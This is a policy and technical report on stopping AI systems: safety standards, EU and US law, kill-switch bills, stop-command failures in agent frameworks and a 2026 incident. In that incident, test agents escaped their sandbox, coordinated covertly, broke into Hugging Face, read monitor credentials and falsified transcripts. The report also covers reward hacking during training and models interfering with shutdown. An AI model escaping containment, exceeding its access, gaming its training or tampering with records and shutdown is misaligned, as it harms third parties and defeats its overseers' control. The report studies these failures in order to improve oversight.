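In the software part of the standard's 2010 edition, a table of design techniques marks AI that corrects faults as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Software that reconfigures itself while running gets the same ratings. A designer can still use a technique that is not recommended by recording the reasons and getting an assessor to agree, although people sometimes cite the AI entry as a ban. The entry also gives little guidance on something like a network that detects people near a machine, because such a network doesn't correct faults.

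ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers much more. It classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. At one extreme, AI makes the safety decision itself, and at the other, it is so well isolated that it cannot influence the safety function. It also sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I.** Engineers can assure it with existing functional safety standards.
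- **Class II.** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would be.
- **Class III.** Engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of methods.

A small fixed network like those in ACAS Xu could plausibly belong in Class II, while a large vision network that retrains itself on site would be hard to classify as anything but Class III. The report offers only guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include requirements as well as guidance and worked examples.

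TR 5469 also discusses using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls. This is probably the easiest way to introduce machine learning into a plant. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. A conventional temperature trip can protect such a plant as it would any other.

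### Self-evolving behaviour in the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most machines with moving parts, from chainsaws to factory robots. It leaves out cars and aircraft, which have their own rules, and machinery for nuclear installations if complying with the regulation might undermine nuclear safety.

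The regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" but, as Cristal Standards (2025) points out, gives no explicit technical definition of the term. An adaptive algorithm clearly qualifies. A locked network may or may not qualify, because it acquired its behaviour through machine learning but stopped changing before the machine was sold.

Whether a learning system performs a safety function affects how a manufacturer gets its product approved. The regulation lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour as higher-risk products if they use machine learning to perform a safety function. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess everything on that list. If the component is built into a machine, this assessment covers only the learning system. A program that learns to plan a robot's movements would not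 be on the list if a separate, conventional device kept people safe.

The regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine that works with some autonomy must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at any time. These limits are close to the fixed envelope that Manheim described. The machine must also be able to record how its safety software made decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

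Learning can make a safety limit inadequate without changing the limit itself. Suppose a light curtain stops a robot arm when somebody walks through the beam. Designers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so if the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres away. The arm might then learn to pack boxes faster by swinging harder, and take 0.8 seconds to stop. A person could now walk 1.28 metres in that time, and the arm could hit them even though the curtain was working. The manufacturer therefore has to cap the arm's speed and load as well as protect the curtain's settings. The regulation requires the risk assessment to cover such hazards if they are foreseeable as part of the machine's intended evolution.

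### Automatic stops and emergency stops

The European Union's Machinery Regulation does require automatic halts:

| Event | Required response |
|---|---|
| Someone opens an interlocked movable guard | A stop command |
| A protective device is no longer fully effective | A stop command |
| The driver of a remote-controlled machine loses control | An automatic and immediate stop |
| A remote-controlled machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or receives no validation signal within a set time | An automatic and immediate stop |
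| An autonomous mobile machine has no active supervisory function | The machine cannot operate |

The supervisory function lets a person receive alerts remotely and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position.

Most machines also need a manual emergency stop, unless it wouldn't reduce the risk. The regulation calls this "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. After other stoppages, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard.

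All the triggers in the table are physical events, faults or lost connections. None requires a machine to halt because its learned behaviour has got worse or its surroundings no longer resemble its training data. A manufacturer may well need an automatic limit to keep a learning machine within its movement space, but such a limit would not detect bad decisions made inside that space.

### Stop buttons and continued learning in the AI Act

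The EU's AI Act applies more broadly, but it relies on a person to stop a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires that the people overseeing a system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, and to disregard or reverse its output. The safe-state requirement means that a provider can't just cut the power if that would be dangerous. But the article sets no time limit for stopping and no condition that would trigger a halt automatically.

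The European Commission's *Article 15* makes an automatic fallback optional: providers may make their systems robust through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The aircraft network misled by the repairs it had prompted would be an example of such a feedback loop. Developers must take measures against the loop, but the article doesn't require the system to stop learning when one appears.

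Under Article 43, a substantial modification to an approved system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. This exemption, which resembles the FDA's change control plans, requires the provider to predict how learning will change the system. That is much easier for monthly retraining on a known kind of data than for a controller that adapts to each factory.

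Most of these duties had not started to apply by October 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028.

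The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act where Articles 14, 15 and 43 no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect parts of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, explains that manufacturers should in principle not have to complete two separate conformity assessments.

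The Commission's list includes the stop function in Article 14 and the feedback-loop rule in Article 15, but not Article 43. Machine makers will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned. A robot that goes on sale in early 2027 will need an ordinary emergency stop and will have to comply with the limits on learning, but an equivalent of the feedback-loop rule may not apply to it for about 18 months.

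Under the European Union's Omnibus, an AI system already on the market when the new duties start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. New units of the same model are exempt too. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether learning in use counts as a change in design. If learning doesn't count, a private water company could install an adaptive system in 2027 and let it learn for years without the rule on continued learning applying. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way.

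### Montana's Right to Compute Act

In 2025, Montana considered but did not enact a shutdown requirement for AI in critical infrastructure. The original version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Operators would also have had to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt and test a plan for running the facility without the AI. The bill did not require an automatic circuit breaker.

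The Montana Legislature removed these duties before passing the bill. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is the enacted version:

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the AI | Ability to disable its control and return to human control | No duty |
| Fallback | A plan to keep the facility running without the AI | No duty |
| Risk management policy | Operator must implement it, test it and review it every year | Operator must develop it after deploying the system |
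| Systems covered | Any AI system that controls critical infrastructure | Only a "critical" AI system |

The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The frameworks named include "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in organisations. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

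The act treats an AI system as critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but doesn't define "consequential decision". The term probably covers software deciding whether to cut off a town's water. It less clearly covers a controller making thousands of small valve adjustments, even though these could together cause a serious accident. The act also exempts systems intended for a "narrow procedural task".

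Accounts of the bill can be misleading because its original title mentioned shutdown capabilities. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that the governor signed the bill on 16 April, but in January 2026 it still described the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* correctly reports that lawmakers removed that requirement.

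The act could also make a later mandate harder to defend. Its main purpose is to limit government restrictions on owning and using computing resources. Any such restriction that infringes on rights to property or free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as one of these interests, but the enacted version lists having a risk management policy instead. The list isn't exhaustive, so Montana could still argue for a shutdown requirement. A company challenging it could respond that lawmakers had removed that interest from the list.

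## AI agents: how long stopping took in 2026 and whether stop commands work

Montana's lawmakers decided in 2025 not to require operators to be able to disable an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI needed to disable AI agents that had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests its agents were running until eight days after the break-in, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own.

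The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sealed environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it did neither. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

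The times below are in UTC. They come from OpenAI, except for the time of the agents' last action, which is from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
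| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and blocks the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model that led the attack |

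The language-model system Hugging Face used to sort its security alerts flagged the intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK. Hugging Face staff cut off access about 46 hours after the agents first ran commands on the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose it was.

Luck also helped reduce the agents' activity against Hugging Face. METR found that a large share of their runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator it had identified, and the activity dropped sharply. METR does not know why the runs ended.

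After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these were credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A monitor for AI agents therefore needs to be as separate from the agents as a refinery's protection system is from its controller.

Early on 20 July, after the tests had been stopped, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

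The breach only partly supports the premise that harm can happen faster than people can react. Some steps were quick. On 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after obtaining the first internal data. But the attack lasted more than two days, while Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes. OpenAI's staff would have had time to stop the agents if they had recognised the danger and decided to act.

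### Signals before the breach

OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the agents. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. OpenAI responders traced the scan to ExploitGym agents and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

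On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI did act on 5 July, but it repaired the service without finding out what the agents were doing with it. It now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

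An automatic trigger could have used at least three of these signals. The simplest trigger would halt any test meant to run offline as soon as it contacts an outside address. It would have tripped on 8 July, about 76 hours before the agents obtained anything from Hugging Face, without anyone having to judge the agents' intentions. OpenAI allowed limited internet access for some other work, so the trigger would have to differ between workloads. The monitor would also have to watch the outer edge of the network from a machine the agents couldn't control.

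A second trigger could count messages between agents that are supposed to be isolated. According to METR, more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first post on the main message board, on the evening of 8 July. A limit of 100 messages would have tripped that night, about two days before the break-in. Arguably, nobody would have thought to count such messages before May, but OpenAI's responders knew about the message board by 27 June.

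A third option is to cap how long an agent may work on one task. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. A cap would resemble the European limit on how often a trading strategy may repeat itself. But it would also stop an agent that was about to solve a hard task honestly, and OpenAI was running the tests to find out how much its models could do.

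OpenAI is relying mainly on software that reads a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", for signs of cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. The company says the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already knew what the software had to find, which weakens this evidence. Still, METR found that the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and showed little sign of trying to disguise it.

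The agents were much more inclined to falsify the record of their actions. METR found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the reliability of a circuit breaker that reads such a record depends on which is right.

OpenAI now also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June the on-call staff had let the run continue even though the alert was real. If the new rule had been in force on 19 July, the pause should have come by about 1 p.m., before the agents read the stored secrets at 2:43 p.m. Because a person still has to act, this is a shutdown capability. OpenAI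 is working on a circuit breaker that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

### Why training belongs with adaptive algorithms

Most models that customers use have fixed weights, so they are locked in the sense used here. A model in reinforcement learning is not locked, because after it attempts a task and receives a score, the training program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers increasingly give models working tools during this process, so a model can act on real computers while its weights are still changing.

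In an example OpenAI gives from its own training, it asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, which earned a high score and made it more likely to do similar things again. OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the July attack and found that cheating had increased as the runs went on. In one run, attempts to probe systems outside the task had also increased.

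A late stop does more harm when the system is still learning. If a chemical plant shuts down late, the reactor may be damaged, but the controller stays the same. The research model that led the attack had trained during the weeks when agents had a message board and unauthorised internet access. Letting these training runs continue may have taught the model the behaviour that OpenAI later had to stop.

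A breaker could track how often a model steps outside its task during training. A cumulative sum like the one for hospital alerts would detect a steady rise, but someone first has to define what counts as stepping outside the task. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut. It plans to set severity-based thresholds for intervening during training.

Agents with fixed weights can also change their behavior as a group by reading one another's notes. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined the attack. Testing one agent in isolation would not have shown how it would behave alongside the others.

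### The pauses of August and September

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. Its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In both cases managers decided to stop without a preset threshold requiring it.

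On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). By 25 September OpenAI had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and operation involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

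OpenAI's threshold for stopping a run had clearly fallen by September, when one agent's contact with an outside service was enough. It had not stopped a run in June over a network scan and an unauthorised message board. The restart condition is much vaguer, because OpenAI says only that it will resume when it is confident it has additional safeguards in place.

### Stop commands in six agent frameworks

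Stopping an agent also depends on the software that carries out the decision. Developers usually run agents through a framework, a program that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results. Most frameworks have commands to cancel a run, set a time limit or pause an agent until a person approves an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these commands in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

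The main tests used no AI model, so any failure came from the framework and not from a model's choices. Khan wrote a very small program for each command, recorded when each action took effect, and decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

| Command | What a user would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | No action until someone decides | Another action in the same step went ahead in all five frameworks that have this command |
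| Resume | Finished actions don't happen again | Two of the five frameworks tested repeated an action |
| Cancel | No action takes effect afterwards | All six let an action finish in at least one setup |
| Time-out | No action takes effect after the deadline | Three let an action finish after reporting the time-out, and a fourth reported it only once the action was done |

Suppose a customer service agent asks at the same time to issue a refund, which needs a manager's approval, and to email the customer that the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. If the manager then rejects the refund, the agent has already told the customer that it is coming. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval went ahead during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later did.

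Cancelling an agent's run often fails because the framework stops waiting for a tool but does not stop the tool. The user is told the run is over while a payment is still going through. This is avoidable, since some frameworks cancelled certain kinds of tool cleanly and one did not allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt.

It is less clear how often any of this causes harm. Khan gave several models ten tasks and counted how often they requested an action needing approval together with another action. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and one DeepSeek model never. The other requests were harmless lookups, so the experiment measured how often the risky pattern appears, not how often it causes harm. When live models ran on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a more realistic customer service benchmark, models made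 their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise on its own.

A framework's developers could reply that they only promised to hold the refund, not the email. Khan accepts that none of the frameworks guarantees a complete pause, and describes the problem as a mismatch between what the commands imply and what they do. A law would have to specify what a pause must stop, because all five frameworks could satisfy one that merely required a "pause" command.

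Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause, cancels rejected ones, refuses repeats and blocks anything that arrives after a cancellation. It prevented every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per change. Khan also proved properties of a model of SoundGate's core and found no difference between that model and the running code over 12 million operations. As with run-time assurance, a small gate is much easier to verify than the agent it controls.

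The repair works only if every action passes through the gate. OpenAI's agents found routes to the outside world besides the intended ones. SoundGate can enforce its rule for network traffic, but it doesn't by itself confine a malicious tool that communicates through shared files or memory. It also assumes that the agent does not tamper with the gate. In controlled experiments, some models have interfered with shutdown, although Financial Express cautions that this does not show that systems in real use would resist it.

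### What stopped 1,213 AI incidents

OpenAI's breach is a single case. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) looked for a pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents using instructions Perez had fixed in advance. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements by set rules and judged the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

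In 972 of the 1,213 cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of those 972, someone had a way to stop it but didn't use it, so 632 cases, or 52% of the total, had no usable stop. Financial Express incorrectly gives that share as 80%. Automatic technical cut-offs stopped only 32 of the other 241 systems. Companies, service providers, officials and courts stopped the rest.

Perez found that in 506 of the 632 cases, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to make someone use it. In the other 126, someone would have had to build the technology. A company that hosts its own model can often withdraw it easily. For example, in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July.

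The result is reversed for systems that act over several steps with little supervision, where the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This is little evidence about agents like OpenAI's, because only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Perez's data also end in May 2026, before the breach.

The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed for 80% of incidents when coding what had stopped the system, but for only 60% when coding whether a stop had been possible. That 60% corresponds to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez has no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps. He also coded deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by rule, although he recognises that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Classifying them as technical gaps would shrink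 the legal majority considerably.

Some of the classifications look inconsistent. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. The case of a shopping mall's security robot that hit a child is therefore classified as not stopped, although the mall withdrew its robots within days. But Uber's crash in Tempe is classified as stopped because the company suspended testing after the pedestrian's death.

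The difference between the two kinds of gap matters for the shutdown bills that lawmakers introduced in 2026. Giving an official the power to order a halt could help where a company can already stop its system. Where there is no way to stop the system, as with some of the vehicles and robots in Perez's data, somebody has to build and test one before such an order can work.

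## Bills that would require a shutdown capability for frontier models

A shutdown law for AI models has to specify what a company must be able to switch off and who may order it to do so. The shutdown requirement that California's legislature passed in August 2024 mainly specified what companies must be able to do. Proposals since July 2026 would also let officials order a shutdown. None of the three plans compared here would require a model to halt automatically at a set limit.

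### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a covered model. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered modified versions of those models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million.

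A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, as well as the model and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies, that were "controlled by a developer". This exempted any copy that someone else had downloaded, so a developer that published a model's weights could have complied by switching off its own servers while thousands of copies ran elsewhere. The legislature probably had little choice, because developers cannot delete copies from other people's computers.

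The inclusion of training was a strength, because a model can learn to cheat at that stage, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

The developer would also have had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. This was the closest the bill came to requiring a trigger condition, but developers would have chosen the conditions themselves, and the shutdown did not have to be automatic. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was following its plan.

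SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing power to have a shutdown capability, which would have worked even if the developer refused to use its own. Anyone operating a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second would have had to be able to cut off a customer who was using enough of it to train a covered model. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

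No official could have ordered either company to stop a model, but the state's Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. The Attorney General could also have sought penalties if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer's penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

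Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, reports that Newsom objected mainly that it targeted all large models regardless of risk, rather than high-risk models of every size. This is a reason to extend the shutdown duty to dangerous small models, but a much weaker reason to drop it for large ones, whose developers already run them on servers they can turn off.

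After the veto, Newsom convened experts to propose an alternative. Their June 2025 report does not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Later that year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) power over a company that meets all of these conditions:

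- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts companies that operate or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A lawyer at Reed Smith said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies would reach the revenue threshold.

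The revenue must come from the covered system itself. On the most natural reading, a company would not need a way to shut down a model it uses only internally, because that model has no customers. A company that launched its first large model in October and earned $400 million from it by December would also be exempt the following year. A company that only publishes weights for others to download may be exempt too, since a download is arguably not a hosted service.

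DHS could close some of these gaps when it updates the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would consider what the systems can do, how companies deploy them and how they release the weights. This partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because DHS could consider risk as well as size.

### What a company would have to be able to do

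Under rules that DHS would issue, a covered company would need the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The list does not mention training. "Shut down" might include it, but the bill doesn't define the term, whereas SB 1047 named training explicitly.

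DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures for cases with evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model's output, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures resemble the degraded states of a Cruise taxi.

The bill does not require companies to test their shutdown capability. DHS could add a testing requirement in its binding rules, which are due within 90 days of enactment, before the voluntary shutdown standards it must publish within 180 days. Without such a requirement, the bill would have the same weakness as a law that made the Buncefield depot install a switch but not test it. In Khan's experiments, all six agent frameworks let an action finish after a user had cancelled the run, which suggests the problem is realistic.

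Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, gives another reason for testing. In a statement published with *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, he points out that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. A shutdown mechanism may therefore fail on a model that resists it, even if it worked on a cooperative one.

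### How an order would work

DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and that DHS would have no direct access to the company's servers.

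| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The company preserves the model's weights and records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied | As soon as practicable |
| The company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| DHS answers | Five days after the request, and silence counts as a refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
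| The order ends | No rule |

A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. DHS would have to check compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report to Congress. The bill has no rule for when a company may switch its model back on, so a company that had fixed the fault could still have to wait for DHS or a court to lift the order.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it couldn't ignore an order for long. A company earning $20 billion a year from one system earns about $55 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. DHS could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be much riskier to defy.

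### The four triggers

Any of these events counts as a covered incident if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- **Interference.** Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- **Serious harm.** The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
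- **Concealment.** The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control.** The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the serious-harm trigger has numerical thresholds, and DHS could confirm that they had been met only after the deaths or losses occurred. The other three triggers could allow an order before anyone is hurt, but they are much vaguer. The definition of loss of control sets no minimum harm, so it might cover a shop's chatbot that recommends a rival's product because it has learned to please customers, a goal the shop did not intend. If it does, a company with millions of users might have to report thousands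 of incidents a day, and the important ones would be hard to find among them.

The bill's trigger is vague, but it requires a proportionate response, so DHS shouldn't shut down a model over a bad shopping recommendation. Companies would still lack guidance on what to report, though. The bill requires DHS to keep updating its definitions of covered companies and systems, but doesn't require this for incidents. It would help to set a minimum level of seriousness for the loss-of-control trigger, such as unauthorised access to someone else's computers.

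### Would the bill have applied to the July breach?

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and to the government's use of an export law against two Anthropic models. But the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so that version can't have been a response to it.

The table sets aside the exclusion for testing and compares what the agents did with each trigger.

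| Trigger | Did the July breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown | Unclear. Agents got back online after staff repaired a service they had taken over, but staff had not ordered the model to shut down |
| Ten deaths or $100 million of damage | Apparently not |
| Concealment | Disputed. METR found false entries in some transcripts, but OpenAI says they did not affect the logs its monitors receive |
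| Loss of control | Probably. OpenAI did not intend the agents to attack another company |

The exclusion could still apply to the whole incident, because the agents were being tested. DHS might answer that the agents had gone outside the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers everything its agents did during the evaluation.

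A second obstacle, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and the test used a model OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model would also have no revenue from customers. DHS would have to base its order on another OpenAI model used in the test, or widen the definition first.

Some exclusion for testing makes sense. Developers run tests partly to find out whether a model resists shutdown, and a law that treated each discovery as an emergency would discourage them from looking. It would be better to exclude only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

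A better definition would not have stopped the attack sooner, because nobody knew whose agents were involved until a week after it ended. A tested shutdown capability might have helped more. OpenAI overlooked one version when it shut down the models involved, and regular drills could have revealed earlier that it did not know everywhere its models were running.

The bill fits the Anthropic case no better. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department acted because the two models were so good at hacking, but none of the four triggers covers a model that is merely capable of causing harm. An emergency order requires an incident that has already occurred, and the text mentions credible risk only in connection with the milder measures that DHS would consider requiring. The bill is therefore narrower than one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes it. He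 says it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

### California's report of November 2026

Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch in an executive order on 18 September 2026, but did not require one. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a "change of tune" prompted by public alarm. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order asked for an assessment of whether a kill switch was technically feasible and would work, with independent checks on its effectiveness.

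California's Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, prepared with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarises the recommendations. Companies would write plans for containing and shutting down their models, independent bodies would verify the plans, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

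The California proposal would require companies to prepare more than the federal bill would. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a company's plan would cover stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, in coordination with its cloud providers. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that companies would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting, the model copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders getting into the shutdown controls.

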